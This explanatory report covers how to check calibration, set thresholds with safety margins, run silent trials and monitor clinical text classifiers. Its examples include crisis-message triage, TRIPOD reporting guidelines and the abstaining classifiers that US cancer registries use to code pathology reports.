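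The live slope of 0.96 was close to ideal, but the intercept greatly changes the threshold needed. Together, they imply that messages with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of about 1.4%. To flag messages with a real risk above 4.8%, as the group's cost ratio required, Cerebral would have needed a predicted-risk threshold of about 16%.

Swaminathan and colleagues say their calibration plot shows reasonable agreement below 10%, but the gap between 5% and 1.4% is hard to see on a plot that runs from 0% to 100%. The clinic should draw a second plot of only the range around its threshold. It should also look at the curve itself, because the calibration intercept and slope can miss an error confined to one range.

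The researchers accept probabilities that are too high because these cause extra false alarms, not missed crises. That preference is reasonable, but it means the classifier no longer follows the agreed cost ratio. It is also unclear what threshold the classifier used. The paper reports 1%, but half of the live non-crisis messages had predicted risks above 1.9%, so a 1% threshold would have flagged more than half of them, instead of the reported 3%.

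Good calibration overall can hide errors that cancel out, so the clinic should repeat the calibration plot for each patient group, site and kind of message. If the classifier's probabilities for one group were half the real risk, a 5% threshold would flag that group's messages only once the real risk reached 10%. The clinic would in effect be treating a missed message from that group as 9 times as bad as a needless review, instead of 19 times as bad.

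Swaminathan and colleagues checked patients aged 18 to 21 separately, because young people may use different language and have a higher risk of suicide attempts. The slope was 1.21 and the intercept −1.34. This group had only about 40 crises, so the data can rule out a very large difference from other patients but not a moderate one.

In Kentucky, the classifier missed 0.01% of reportable breast cancer reports and 0.05% of lung cancer reports. Its highest miss rates were for rare cancers, such as those of the tongue and gum. The false alarm rate also varied between the facilities that sent the reports, and was no lower for facilities that sent more reports.

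### Recalibrating and testing again

If the probabilities are wrong but rank the messages well, the clinic can recalibrate them. It should fit the correction on one part of the labelled sample and test it on another, keeping each patient's messages together in one part. Fitting on earlier weeks and testing on later ones is even stricter, because the clinic will also be using the classifier on later messages.

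A correction fitted to an unrepresentative sample can worsen calibration. On Cerebral's enriched sample, low predicted risks were too low, so a correction fitted there would have raised a 5% prediction. On live messages, the same prediction should have been lowered to about 1%. The researchers had also retrained the model in between, so the sample may not explain the whole difference.

Recalibration can work very well on average. In *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness*, two standard methods reduced the models' large calibration errors on biomedical text to between 0.1% and 4.1% at best. But an error of 4 points would be nearly as large as the clinic's 5% threshold, so the clinic still has to check calibration near that threshold.

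Local labels can be used to improve a confidence measure or to set its threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the two uses with 1,000 labelled questions about medical images and an error limit of 20%. They could accept 6.8% of the five models' answers when they used all the labels to set the threshold, and 37.6% when they used half of them to retrain the confidence measure.

For a single strong model with 500 labels, the result was the reverse. Using all the labels to set the threshold allowed 48.7% of the model's answers to be accepted, compared with only 5.1% when half the labels were used for retraining. A small clinic whose classifier already ranks messages well may therefore do best to use its labels to set the threshold rather than retrain the classifier.

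The threshold also needs a safety margin. The most permissive threshold that met the 20% limit on the labelled questions broke it on new questions in 14 of 36 cases. When the researchers allowed for chance in choosing the threshold, this happened in 1 of 20 cases. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.8, which needs no labels, broke the limit in 12 of 28 cases. No method could guarantee an error rate of 5%. The image models were right only 31% to 72% of the time, so a good text classifier should be able to meet stricter limits, but it would still need a margin.

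### Running silently, then monitoring

Before anyone acts on the flags, the classifier should run on live messages for some weeks without showing its output to the staff who answer them. The clinic can then compare when the classifier flagged each urgent message with when staff read it. If nurses already read most urgent messages within the hour, even a well-calibrated classifier will add little.

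Real warnings can go unseen during a silent test. In the Kenyan study described earlier, a young adult with chest pain died after the assistant, running silently, had produced several red alerts. Someone outside the test should therefore check the messages with the highest probabilities each day and be allowed to intervene.

Results become harder to interpret once staff can see the flags, because they look more closely at flagged messages than at the rest. Cerebral's specialists press a button to mark each flag as appropriate or not, which gives a running count of false alarms. Finding missed messages requires regularly reviewing a random sample of unflagged ones.

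Daily detection rates vary a good deal by chance. Cerebral's classifier caught between 89% and 100% of known crises, depending on the day, but there were only about 18 crises a day. Even with a constant true detection rate of 97.5%, it would miss two or more crises on about 7% of days. If the classifier were withdrawn after every such day, it would be withdrawn about twice a month.

The clinic should decide before launch what would make it withdraw the classifier. For example, nurses could label 200 random unflagged messages a week, and the clinic could suspend the classifier if three or more of the 800 from any four-week period were urgent. If 0.05% of unflagged messages were urgent, this would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of four-week periods. If the rate rose to 0.5%, it would happen in about three quarters of them. The clinic has to keep enough staff to return to its old routine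 if it suspends the classifier.

Changes elsewhere in the software can alter the output of a classifier that has not changed. When Hands and colleagues reran the Seattle classifier on reports it had previously rejected, it flagged 1.8% of them. Routine updates and changes in the laboratories' data had altered the text that other software extracted from the same reports. The clinic can detect such changes by storing a few hundred messages and running the classifier on them after every update. If any probability changes, the clinic should find out why before relying on the flags again.

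### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD is a set of guidelines for reporting studies of models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. Swaminathan and colleagues followed the original version. TRIPOD+AI replaced it in 2024 and also covers machine learning. Under the new guidelines, researchers should specify the measures and plots they use to evaluate a model, such as those for calibration, discrimination and clinical utility. They should also report confidence intervals and results for important subgroups, and describe any recalibration.

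TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, adapts the TRIPOD guidelines to language models and emphasises human oversight and performance measures that suit the task. Calibration is one such measure for a classifier whose probabilities decide which messages a nurse reads first, but it may not apply to a model that drafts replies and gives no probability.

Both are reporting guidelines and set no minimum standard of calibration. A study could follow either one in full and still report a classifier that is unfit for clinical use.

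### Pathology reports in cancer registries

For several years, US cancer registries have used a classifier that abstains. It reads pathology reports and fills in the cancer's site, subsite, cell type (histology), side of the body and behaviour (whether the tumour is malignant). The registries belong to or work with SEER, the National Cancer Institute's cancer statistics programme.

SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter of the registries' manual, describes software that codes a report automatically when its confidence is high enough. In the most confident group, accuracy is above 97% for each field and for all fields together. When confidence is slightly lower, the software codes some of the reports and sends a random sample to staff as a check. Staff code the remaining reports, with up to three suggestions for each field. The manual warns them that the score beside a suggestion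 "does not indicate probability" and shows only which suggestion ranks higher.

High accuracy requires frequent abstention. In a March 2024 presentation, Hanson and Hsu said that 23% to 27% of reports were coded automatically, with more than 98% accuracy, and estimated that this saved about 14,000 hours of work a year across 19 registries. Six months later, Hanson's *AI in Medicine* (2024) gave the same range on one slide and about 32% on another. Either way, people still had to code at least two thirds of the reports.

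In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a related classifier on 1.04 million reports. It learned during training when to abstain, and they tuned it to reach 97% accuracy on the reports it did code. They show which fields cause most of the abstentions.

| Field | Possible values | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy when it answered | Share abstained on |
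|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 70 | 91.8% | 97.6% | 17.5% |
| Subsite | 325 | 68.7% | 97.5% | 72.0% |
| Histology | 599 | 78.6% | 97.5% | 78.5% |
| Side of the body | 7 | 91.7% | 97.6% | 21.5% |
| Behaviour | 4 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.3% |
| All five together | | 52.2% | 97.5% | 87.3% |

The 97% target applies to the average across all reports, and common cancers dominate that average. A registry that checked only overall accuracy would therefore have missed the classifier's poor performance on the less common types of breast cancer. The classifier abstained on 97.6% of reports of those types, and when it assigned one of them, it was right only 4.8% of the time.

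The classifier abstains on some reports because the text does not contain the answer, and in those cases abstaining is correct. Registry staff may choose a code using several reports or other records, while the classifier reads one report at a time. A short message from a patient can also be incomplete, and a nurse may have to phone the patient to find out whether it is urgent.

A model can also abstain more often on the cases that matter most. Hanson describes another model, which detects whether a cancer has spread and abstains when its confidence is below 95.5%. It abstained on 48% of reports of cancers that had spread, but on only 18% of reports of cancers that had not. If a classifier of patient messages behaved the same way, it would leave about half of the urgent messages for a person to judge, and a nurse would have to read all the messages it left as promptly as the ones it flagged.
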